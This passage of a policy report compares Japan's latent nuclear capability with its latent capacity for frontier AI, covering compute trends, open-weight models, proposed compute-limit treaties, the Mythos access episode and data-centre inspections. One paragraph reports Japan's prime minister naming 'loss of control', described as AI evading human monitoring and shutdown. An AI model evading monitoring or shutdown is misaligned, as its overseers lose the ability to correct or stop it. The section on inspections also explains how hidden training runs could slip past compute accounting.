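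SoftBank calculated that its debts came to 15.9 per cent of the value of its holdings at the end of September, below its normal limit of 25 per cent. But that figure depends on the value of OpenAI, whose shares did not trade on a stock exchange. SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion, about $45 billion more than it had then paid, and had not changed the valuation since March, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, an analysis on a German investors' site. Stock market investors were less confident. SoftBank's shares lost more than half their value between June and 10 November (ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026)), and fell another 14.5 per cent on 20 November.

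In return, SoftBank gets a share of any future profits OpenAI makes. It also has a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, that sells OpenAI's tools to Japanese companies, and being a large shareholder may help its customers get early access to new models. Its 13 per cent stake does not give it control of OpenAI. SoftBank is not known to have any right to OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI's researchers do not work for it. If the American government told OpenAI to stop serving foreign customers, SoftBank's stake would not preserve Japan's access.

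Japan's utilities own the plutonium held for them in Britain and France, though Japan cannot bring it home without American consent, whereas SoftBank only owns shares in a company that owns the model. SoftBank's investment proves that someone in Japan can raise tens of billions of dollars for AI, which is what a frontier programme would cost. But most of this money is already spent or committed, and Son borrowed it on the strength of holdings in foreign technology companies. Lenders might be less willing to finance a Japanese laboratory that had no product.

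### What is latent and what is missing

A component counts as latent capacity if Japan could redirect it to training a frontier model, even if it is now doing something else.

| Component | What Japan could use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | A pilot line at Rapidus; strong makers of materials and equipment; TSMC's factories in Kumamoto | A proven advanced process in Japanese hands |
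| Accelerators | More than 16,000 at AIST and SoftBank alone | A competitive design of its own, high-bandwidth memory and large-scale packaging |
| Sites and power | Old factories with large connections; restarted reactors | A centre of a gigawatt or more |
| People | Teams that have trained models of up to hundreds of billions of parameters | Experience of a run at the frontier |
| Money | A willing government, large industrial companies and SoftBank's ability to borrow | A commitment on the scale of SoftBank's to OpenAI |
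| Law | No legal barrier to training | Nothing |

The accelerators already in Japan are the nearest thing it has to a stockpile. Nvidia cannot easily take them back, and they would keep working if the United States stopped selling more. Japan could use them to train a GPT-4-class model within months. To train a much larger one, it would need new accelerators, which are American designs whose export Washington could block.

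People may be almost as hard to obtain. Japan's electronics industry association forecasts that the country will need 40,000 more semiconductor engineers, according to RIETI's *Japan’s ambitious semiconductor plan*. Rapidus had just over 1,000 permanent employees at the end of 2025. Training a frontier model may take only some hundreds of people, but they are among the most sought-after employees in the world, and American laboratories can pay them more.

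Japan's position in AI is therefore closer to its nuclear position in the late 1960s than to its nuclear position today. When the Cabinet Research Office's group studied the possibility of a Japanese bomb in 1968, the country had capable engineers and a growing civil nuclear industry, but its reactors would run on American fuel and it had no plant to separate plutonium. Noetra's machine is still a plan, as the Tokai plant was then. Rapidus has built its factory and is running a pilot line there, but has not yet shown it can mass-produce chips.

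## How fast latent capacity decays in nuclear arms and in AI

A latent capability needs upkeep because materials decay, plants corrode, people retire, and whatever a state might want to build can become harder to build. This last problem is much greater for AI than for nuclear weapons. A first atomic bomb is no harder to build than it was in 1945, but the computing power that goes into the leading AI models has been growing severalfold every year.

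### Plutonium keeps

Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes that decay at very different rates. Plutonium-239, which makes up most of it, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly all of it remains after decades of storage. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium-241, which emits gamma rays. Older plutonium is therefore more hazardous to handle. Workers need more shielding, and the owner may have to purify the material before a factory can make it into fuel, which adds work and expense.

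Japan's plutonium stocks lose little to decay. According to the Cabinet Office, the Japanese plutonium in Britain fell from 21,713 to 21,693 kilograms during 2025, presumably because of decay. The 20-kilogram loss equals two and a half significant quantities but is less than 0.1 per cent of that stock. The reprocessing and fuel plants in Japan recorded a decay loss of 2.3 kilograms out of about 7,700. Japan's spent fuel contained another 201 tonnes of unseparated plutonium, about 10 tonnes more than a year earlier.

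### Skills and plants age faster

The usual argument that nuclear capability can fade is that it depends on people's expertise. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. If the designers stop work and train no successors, a state that later wants a bomb must partly reinvent it.

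MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support to copy it, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Weapons designers at the two main American laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. At the time, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

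The Soviet and British delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to produce their plutonium, whereas Japan already has some. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument applies better to a reliable arsenal than to a first bomb.

The argument about tacit knowledge also applies better to states that once had weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of this knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* quotes the American analyst Christopher Ford, who thinks a former nuclear power could find weapons design "terribly hard to re-learn". Japan is not known to have ever had weapons designers, so it has no such knowledge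 to lose, but it can lose the ability to run its plutonium plants.

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is a useful case for studying how latent capacity decays, because it stopped its test runs with spent fuel in 2008. Its operator, JNFL, describes the consequences in *六ヶ所再処理工場の安定運転に向けた取組みについて* ("Efforts towards stable operation of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant", 2025). Idle pipes and valves may leak, stick or clog, so JNFL has to run them again to check. Some of the manufacturers that supplied the plant have left the business or stopped making parts, and JNFL lists passing on skills to younger staff as a separate problem.

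To give its operators practice, JNFL made 83 staff placements at the French plant at La Hague between November 2021 and March 2025. Each lasted about a month and coincided with a start-up or shutdown. One trainee learned what the shearing machine and the falling end pieces of the fuel sound like. Another said that watching the instruments taught details that desk study could not. Japan had to go abroad for this kind of knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit.

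The hardware has held up better. JNFL has collected about 40,000 wall-thickness measurements from the equipment most exposed to nitric acid, and reports that all were within the design margins, with no marked corrosion. Under the schedule in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would next separate plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027. JNFL evidently believes the plant can still do so after a gap of about nineteen years.

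Japan's fast reactors have aged worse. The Joyo reactor has been idle since 2007. According to Jiji Press, its operator has postponed the restart twice, most recently because the regulator wanted detailed geological data on the earthquake reinforcement. The Japan News' *Japan to Pursue Fuel Production for Fast Reactors* (2024) reported that the equipment for making Joyo's fuel had become too old to pass a safety review easily. About 80 unused fuel rods were left, perhaps enough for ten years, and a new fuel plant would cost tens of billions of yen.

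During Monju's long shutdown, the organisation running it seems to have deteriorated at least as much as the reactor. Monju restarted in May 2010, more than fourteen years after its sodium fire, and that August a fuel transfer device fell into the reactor vessel. Two years later, the operator was found to have skipped 9,679 required equipment checks, according to Nippon.com's *Monju Fast-Breeder Reactor Set for Decommissioning*.

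All these plants produce or use plutonium, but Japan could get material for a first weapon without any of them. Their decline would matter more if Japan wanted better plutonium or a steady supply. Estimates of how long Japan would take to build a small warhead barely changed between 1967 and 2006, and the bomb required was no more complicated at the later date. A force that could survive a Chinese attack, however, gets harder to build because China's missiles keep improving.

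### A fixed cluster and a moving frontier

In AI, the frontier keeps advancing. Dividing a frontier model's training compute by a cluster's sustained speed, as with ABCI 3.0, gives the time the cluster would need to train that model, and comparing this time across successive frontier models gives a simple estimate of how much the advance matters.

Suppose a country stays out of frontier AI but keeps a cluster of chips that could repeat the training run of today's leading model in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. If that growth continues and the country adds no chips, after one year it will need 500 days to match the frontier, and after two years it will need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. Its capacity relative to the frontier halves about every five months. Epoch AI puts the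 growth rate between 4 and 6 times a year with 90 per cent confidence, which gives a halving time of about four and a half to six months.

Even the 500-day run is unrealistic. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI judges runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. By the end of such a run, a developer would be using old chips and old methods, and might do better to start later. The country's cluster would reach the one-year limit in less than ten months.

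The frontier also keeps advancing while the cluster runs. If the country starts training immediately, it comes closest to the frontier after about 227 days, when it has done 83 per cent as much computation as the newest frontier model needed. It then falls behind again. If it waits a year to start, it reaches at most 17 per cent, and if it waits two years, 3 per cent.

That calculation assumes the country can use the latest training methods. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, and estimates of how fast they do so vary widely. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, and the country misses all of these gains. To keep up with its old methods, it would need 15 to 30 times more computation every year. The 100 days would become 1,500 to 3,000 days after one year, and the country's relative capacity would halve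 every two and a half to three months. This is a worst case, because researchers publish many of their methods and a country with good universities would learn a fair share of the rest.

The baseline figure of 5 is doubtful for two reasons. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. Also, the model trained with the most compute is not necessarily the most capable. Epoch lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests, yet Epoch estimates that it used only about an eighth as much training compute. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. Grok 4's training compute might therefore be the wrong target for a country trying to match the frontier.

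Growth could also slow. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories have expanded their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's total. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the country's 100 days would become 250 after one year and 625 after two, and its relative capacity would still halve every nine months.

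### Chips, staff and power

Physical wear adds little to this loss. Even if a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, the cluster would take more than six years to lose half its computing power. It loses four-fifths of its relative worth in a year because the frontier advances. Over the same period, the plutonium in Britain loses less than a thousandth of its mass.

Replacing the chips on an ordinary schedule would not help much either. Epoch estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. If the country replaced its whole cluster after four years for the same money, it would get about five times the power. That makes up for only one of the four years of growth at the frontier. To keep pace, the country would have to more than triple its spending every year.

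In a latent AI programme, expertise probably decays faster than chips do. If a fifth of a training team left each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about three years. Those who stayed would still know how to train the models of the year they stopped. They could keep up with published research, but teams learn how very large training runs fail mostly by having one fail, much as JNFL's operators had to go to La Hague to learn. Preserving this skill would require the programme to keep training fairly large models.

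It would also need spare computing power for experiments, which the model does not include. Epoch reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for less than half of AI companies' spending on computing for research and development. A team that had to repeat all the experiments would therefore need more than 200 days of cluster time in total for a 100-day final run, though it could skip some dead ends if others had already written about them.

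Electricity supply is the component of latent AI capacity that decays most slowly. A site with a large grid connection takes a long time to obtain, but it will still be useful when its first chips are obsolete. Epoch finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. A country that wanted to preserve latent capacity cheaply might do better to keep powered sites ready than to fill them with chips it did not plan to use.

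### If the target stays fixed

The result reverses if the country only wants a particular level of ability, such as a model good enough to translate intercepted messages or find faults in its own software. Better methods then reduce the computation it needs. If that computation falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a model that takes 100 days to train today will take between 17 and 33 days next year on the same cluster.

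Recent models suggest that gains of this kind are real. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148, although its training took only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a quarter of GPT-4's total. A cluster that needed 100 days to train GPT-4 could do the computation for Kimi K2.5, a much better model, in 28 days. Japan's public machine, ABCI 3.0, could do the same computation in about four weeks if one team had sole use of it.

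Kimi K2.5 even scores about the same as Grok 4, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated computation. That gap is too large to attribute to six months of better methods. The estimate for Grok 4 may be wrong, xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, and a later developer can save work by training on the output of earlier models. The comparison shows that a follower may need far less computation than the leader did, but it does not give a rate of progress.

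The table gives the time the 100-day cluster would need under each assumption, if the country added no chips:

| Target | After one year | After two years | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier, growing 5 times a year, with current methods | 500 days | 2,500 days | Halves every 5 months |
| The same frontier, with methods that never improve | 1,500–3,000 days | 22,500–90,000 days | Halves every 2.5–3 months |
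| A slower frontier, growing 2.5 times a year, with current methods | 250 days | 625 days | Halves every 9 months |
| Today's level of ability, with current methods | 17–33 days | 3–11 days | Doubles every 5–8 months |

The last row is the fairest comparison with a first atomic bomb, because in both cases the target is fixed. By that measure, AI capacity does not decay faster than nuclear capacity, and it grows as long as the country keeps its chips running and its staff up to date.

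Whether a fixed target is realistic depends on what the model is for. A model that runs a factory works just as well after a foreign model improves, but one that defends a power grid might become less effective, since attackers will have the newer model. Many of the reasons a government would worry about falling behind in AI involve this kind of competition with an adversary. An old atomic bomb, by contrast, would still destroy a city even if the other side had better ones.

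### Open-weight models as a new starting point

A country can also use models that others have trained. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months. If those figures hold, a country that never trains a model can download a new one every few months that is nearly as good as the best closed models, so its position does not decay.

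The lag is probably longer than four months. The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, so an 8-point rise would normally take nearly seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the pair Epoch uses to illustrate the size of the gap, came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October, and about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

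Developers also have an incentive to train for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By its own account, the data are imperfect, and running open models through outside companies can make them look worse than they are. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months.

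Either figure is much better for a non-developer than the fixed-cluster model implies. The lag has stayed roughly constant as the frontier has advanced, so each new release closes most of the gap that has opened since the last one. The country can also adapt a released model to its own needs for a small fraction of the original cost.

This renewal depends on foreign companies. Four Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, published most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table. Any of them could stop publishing, by choice or on Beijing's orders. The country would keep the models it had downloaded, but it would then fall behind as fast as the frontier moved. After a year it would be at least sixteen months behind, and to catch up it would have to rely on its own chips and staff. The weights contain the result of a training run, but not the data or working experience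 behind it.

### If an agreement froze the frontier

Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model more capable than today's best, but research on methods continued. The computation needed to reach a given capability would fall every year. A training run that took 100 days on a fixed cluster would take only 17 to 33 days on the same cluster a year later. Latent capacity would grow in every country that owned chips, including those that had never trained a frontier model. The agreement would become harder to enforce each year, since a violator would need less equipment and less time.

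The effect of such an agreement would depend on what it restricted. If it limited training compute but not capability, developers would keep improving models within the limit, and the frontier would advance more slowly. If it also limited compute for experiments, progress in methods would probably slow, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. If research stopped altogether, latent capacity would change only as chips failed and people left. This last case is closest to the nuclear one and probably the hardest to enforce.

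### When AI capacity decays faster, and breakout time

Latent AI capacity therefore decays faster than latent nuclear capacity only under certain conditions:

- The country wants to match the current frontier, or needs to because its rivals have it.
- Leading developers increase their training compute faster than the country adds chips.
- The country cannot get a good enough open-weight model from abroad, or cannot accept being several months behind.

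The first two conditions describe the present fairly well for a country competing in cyber operations or military planning. The third does not yet hold, since capable open-weight models keep appearing. If all three held, latent capacity would decay much faster in AI than in nuclear arms. The Joyo reactor has been idle for nineteen years, and Japan still expects to restart it. An AI cluster left alone for two years could not train a frontier model.

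Estimates of breakout time therefore need a date. An estimate of how many months Japan would need to build a crude bomb will be about as accurate in five years as it is now. But a 100-day estimate for a country to train a frontier model will be badly wrong by the following year unless the country has bought more chips or the frontier has slowed.

For a country without enough chips, construction is the main delay. Suppose such a country decides today to build a gigawatt-scale site and opens it about two years later. At the present rate, a frontier model would by then take about 29 times as much computation as today's. A site sized to match today's frontier in 100 days would need about eight years to match the new one, so the country would have to guess the future frontier's size and build for that. If it wanted only today's level of ability, better methods would have cut the training run to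 ten days or less, and construction would account for almost all of the breakout time.

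## Whether Japan would forgo frontier AI and keep the means to build it

No treaty requires Japan to forgo frontier AI, and no government has proposed one that would. The proposals so far come from researchers, campaigners and the head of one AI company. They differ on whether the United States would have to stop too, which matters a great deal to Japan.

### What people have proposed

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the compute used to train any one model and restrict research into better algorithms. Small training runs would need no approval.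 Members would keep their AI chips in facilities open to monitoring. They would also control exports of chips and the inputs for making them.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes limiting computation through a new agency modelled on the IAEA. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement. Other countries could then join and get technical help, or stay out and lose access to the best hardware. Japan might count as one of the negotiators if Rapidus succeeds.

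*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their leadership in AI in a similar way, by regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits and using their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. American companies would therefore keep training frontier models.

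Other campaigners would begin with middle powers such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which have large economies but do not lead in AI. These countries would renounce superintelligence together and use trade to press the great powers to do the same. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made a similar-sounding but more general claim in Tokyo on 28 October 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Japanese, German Leaders Adopt Economic Security Declaration*, he thought the two countries could together prevent major powers from doing whatever they wanted. But the declarations he and Takaichi adopted that day were on economic security and on cooperation in technology, including AI.

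The idea of slowing down reached the AI industry in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. The same month, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Neither the essay nor the dialogue set a limit that Japan could be asked to accept.

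MIRI's draft would treat Japan more equally than the NPT does, because the leading powers would stop as well. O'Keefe's plan is closer to the NPT, because a few countries would hold the most powerful technology and promise to share its benefits. In 1966 an official told the Americans that Japan could not bear permanent second-class rank, and that objection presumably applies more to O'Keefe's plan than to MIRI's.

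### What the Japanese government has said

The government has not publicly said whether it would support a slowdown. It came closest on 9 November 2026, when Prime Minister Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security by video. In her summary of the meeting, reprinted in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), she named "loss of control" as a security challenge alongside cyberattacks. ASCII.jp explains the term as AI evading human monitoring and shutdown, making control extremely hard to regain. Takaichi said governments could pursue safety in various ways, including oversight, and should discuss them with innovation in mind.

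The meeting ended with a declaration that Japan did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories would build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results, and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers would disclose known risks and keep a way to switch their systems off. As reported, the declaration sets no limits on training. Japan's chief government spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said the country was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

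Japan is unlikely to volunteer for a cap on compute if it would not sign the French declaration. But the refusal may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with AI. Japan launched its own principles, the Hiroshima AI Process, at the G7 in 2023, and wants to host an AI summit soon. The Japanese Foreign Ministry told a UN meeting in July that about 70 countries and regions supported the process. Japan has a reason to avoid another country's framework while it promotes its own, and it could still sign the French declaration, which remains open to new signatories.

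Takaichi's domestic policy is less ambiguous. On 10 July she told ministers that high-performance AI was directly linked to national strength, and that Japan had to secure the ability to develop and use AI for security and cyber defence (Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화*). The cabinet revised its AI Basic Plan four days later. In October she said she would make the five years from April 2027 a period of intensive investment in 17 sectors, including AI and semiconductors (Jiji Press's *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*). A joint statement with France also says that both countries need to strengthen their own AI capabilities, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's summary, *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*.

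Her party may see independence a little differently. The contents page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) refers to a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", which suggests that the party cares less about owning a Japanese version of everything and more about keeping control over how Japan uses AI, wherever it comes from. That goal would be easier to reconcile with giving up frontier training, though the phrase doesn't commit anyone to giving it up.

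### How Japan got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first gave it to only about 50 organisations. Some American banks had it that month, but Japanese banks, which run a lot of old software, did not.

Japan sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US Treasury. On 12 May its three largest banks met the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Tokyo, and the government also asked Washington to give them access (Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Bessent promised access within two weeks (The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). Anthropic granted it on 2 June, a few days late and eight weeks after unveiling the model, when it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.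 The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said Japan was "very grateful" (Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Major banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the week before (Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government showed how easily it could take such access away when it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026)). Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026)).

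Katayama wrote that weekend that the rights granted to Japan, which rested on an agreement between her office and the US Treasury, had not changed. On 16 June she nevertheless said that the United States should explain itself, according to Swissinfo's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*. She may have been right about the rights, since the order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Japan had access to the earlier Mythos. Even so, the Treasury's promise had not protected Japan from an export control order, which is the Commerce Department's responsibility.

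American users also regained access first. In late June Washington let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Reuters reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after the order.

The interruption did not deter Japanese banks, which were working with Google and Anthropic on cyber defence by August, according to *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026). OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It is unclear whether any Japanese bank or agency is among them.

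### From the umbrella to guaranteed access

If Japan gave up frontier AI on the terms it accepted for nuclear arms, the equivalent of the American promise to defend it would be a promise of access to the best American models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has already advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". CNAS wanted to make the United States the preferred partner in AI, not to slow AI development, but its reasoning is close to that of extended deterrence.

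Promised access to AI is only partly like the nuclear umbrella, because it has to be delivered every day. If the umbrella has worked, it has done so without anyone using a weapon, whereas a bank needs its model every morning. Japan could not know whether the United States would honour the umbrella until a war came, but it would know within minutes if a model stopped working. This makes promised access easier to test. The promise is also much easier to break, since cutting off an ally's software for eighteen days is a far less serious step for a president than abandoning the ally in a war.

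Japan's access to American frontier AI would also depend on the company that owns the model. Johnson could give Satō his assurance because the American government owned its nuclear weapons. Anthropic owns its models, and might withdraw one because it was dangerous, unprofitable or in legal trouble. Japan would need both the government's permission and the company's willingness.

A copy of the weights on Japanese soil would solve part of this. The nearest nuclear equivalent is hosting American nuclear weapons, so Japan would be asking for the AI version of something its non-nuclear principles forbid. American guards might keep the copy, and a contract might specify when they could switch it off. But weights are easier to steal than bombs, and the US government has treated their location as a security matter. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's "AI diffusion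 rule", published in January 2025, regulated the storage of advanced weights in every country.

### From programmatic consent to a training limit

Since 1988 Japan has been able to reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants without asking each time. A compute limit would work in a similar way, because a laboratory that stayed under it could train what it liked. How much this was worth would depend on the number. The table applies the earlier estimates of computing speed to three possible limits, chosen for illustration:

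| Limit on one training run (operations) | Time to reach it on ABCI 3.0 | Time on Noetra's planned machine | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5 days | 6 hours | PLaMo-100B, which Japan has already trained |
| 10²⁵ | 48 days | 2.6 days | A repeat of GPT-4, but not of the better Kimi K2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 months | 26 days | A repeat of Grok 4 |

The lowest limit would ban something Japan already does, and Tokyo would surely resist it. Either of the other two might leave much of what Noetra wants to do for factories and robots legal. But as the third column shows, Noetra's machine could exceed any of the three limits within a month of a decision to do so, with no construction or new equipment.

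The nuclear consent was also meant to last, and Japan relied on it when building Rokkasho. An AI limit could not be as steady, because training methods keep improving. *Keep the Future Human* would therefore let the agency it proposes lower the limit to compensate. Japanese companies might invest in a machine and then be allowed to do less with it every year.

MIRI's draft departs further from the nuclear model by restricting research. Nothing in the NPT stopped Japanese physicists from publishing on shock waves, and Japan's reactor engineers kept their skills by running reactors. Under the draft, Japan could keep its chips but not experiment with new ways of training, so its teams would forget how to do that work and it would lose many of the people who could use the chips. MIRI presumably sees this as a merit, since the draft is designed to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence.

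### From safeguards to compute monitoring

Chips are in some ways easier to watch than nuclear material. A handful of companies make the advanced ones, so an agency could count them as they leave the factory, much as inspectors count fuel assemblies. MIRI's draft would add reports from owners, monitoring of electricity use, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence services.

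Running a finished model (inference) uses the same hardware as training a new one, and a data centre may do both on the same day. The inspectors MIRI proposes would first have to tell the two apart. IAEA inspectors don't have this problem with plutonium, because it is the same substance whatever its owner intends to do with it.

Accounting for computation would pose a problem similar to the one at Rokkasho. Suppose inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the computation on Noetra's machine. The missing 1 per cent would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and fourteen times the lowest limit in the table. Someone could do that much with about 275 of the 27,500 chips. Inspectors would therefore need to check what each group of chips was doing, because a total for the building would not reveal this use. If they missed it, they might never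 find out, because copying a model onto a disk doesn't leave a gap in the accounts the way stealing plutonium does.

Japan would probably ask for simple inspections that relied on its own system, as it did with the IAEA. Its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, has the beginnings of a national inspector. A Cabinet Office paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, records that Takaichi gave instructions to expand the institute towards 200 people, the size of its British counterpart. The LDP had put the staff at 30. The draft of July's AI plan also told the institute to work with developers and foreign governments to gain access to the newest models (Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*). Testing models is quite different from inspecting data centres, but some of the skills would carry over.

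Vague definitions would be another risk. Japan's promise might leave unclear whether an American company could train a frontier model in a data centre in Hokkaido. Both governments might find it convenient not to settle the question, as they did with nuclear weapons on American ships visiting Japan.

### From parity with Euratom to parity with Europe and Korea

In the 1970s Japan insisted on terms no worse than Euratom's. It would probably want the same rules as Europe for AI too, and the diffusion rule shows that it couldn't assume it would get them. The rule divided countries into three groups and let only a small group of close allies buy chips almost freely. Japan and South Korea were in that group, but some members of the European Union, including Poland, were not. Before the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would replace it.

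Japan did about as well as other allies in getting access to Mythos, and worse than American companies. CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* reported in May that Anthropic had not yet extended access to European and British banks either. Parity with Europe therefore looks attainable for Japan, but parity with the United States doesn't unless the Americans accept the same limits.

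The nuclear precedent fits South Korea worst. Japan received consent to reprocess spent fuel, and South Korea never did. In AI, Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that every large training cluster needs. South Korea would have no reason to accept less than Japan, and could use its position in memory production to resist any such proposal. It would keep whatever latent capacity Japan kept, and so would Germany, France and many other countries.

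### Why Japan might agree

Japan has no frontier AI to give up, much as the LDP's 1969 briefing said it had no freedom to arm. Keeping the chips, power and engineers would also protect Japan if Washington broke a promise, and might make Washington less likely to break one, as Kubo had hoped the nuclear option would. But that leverage depends on what Japan could build, which at present is a model about as good as GPT-4.

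Japan has more leverage through its suppliers. MIRI's draft agreement depends on controlling the inputs for making chips, many of which come from Japan. If Japan refused to enforce the agreement, there would be a large gap in those controls. In 1970 Japan could have embarrassed the NPT's supporters by staying out, but the treaty did not need Japanese exports to function. Japan could ask for a lot in return for its cooperation on AI, and guaranteed access would be an obvious request.

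Takaichi has said that loss of control over AI is a security problem that crosses borders. If she means it, Japan would gain from an agreement that stops other countries' developers, even though it would also give something up at home.

### Why it might refuse

Japan has no memory of AI comparable to Hiroshima, and no group like the atomic bomb survivors would punish a prime minister for building a better model. Takaichi talks about AI as a source of growth, and it might also relieve Japan's labour shortage, which nuclear weapons could not do.

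Civilian and forbidden work also overlap much more in AI than in nuclear technology. Japan could renounce the bomb without losing electricity because warheads and electricity are made in different plants. But a cluster that trains a model for factories can also train a frontier model, so any limit on frontier training could also limit industrial training. Industry lobbied hard over the burden of nuclear inspections in the 1970s, when only a few companies handled nuclear material. Far more companies would stand to lose from data centre inspections.

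June's cut-off lets opponents of forgoing frontier AI argue easily that Japan waited eight weeks for a model, and that ten days after it got access, Washington barred every foreigner from the model's successors. Supporters can answer that Japan got access before most of the world and that the ban lasted less than three weeks. Both accounts are accurate, but a minister asked to renounce frontier AI permanently would probably remember the opponents' account.

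The last objection matters more to the other parties than to Japan. If thirty countries kept enough chips to restart frontier AI development, any of them could break the agreement within months. Whether Schell's weaponless deterrence would work in AI depends on how much a short lead matters. If a few months' lead let a cheating country use its AI systems to speed up its own research, its rivals might not catch up, and it would be bad for every country to adopt Japan's preferred position. People who draft these agreements therefore have good reason to allow less latency than Japan would want to keep.

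### Three cases

No Japanese official has publicly discussed such a bargain, so what follows is inference from Japan's nuclear record, its current policy and its response to the Mythos affair.

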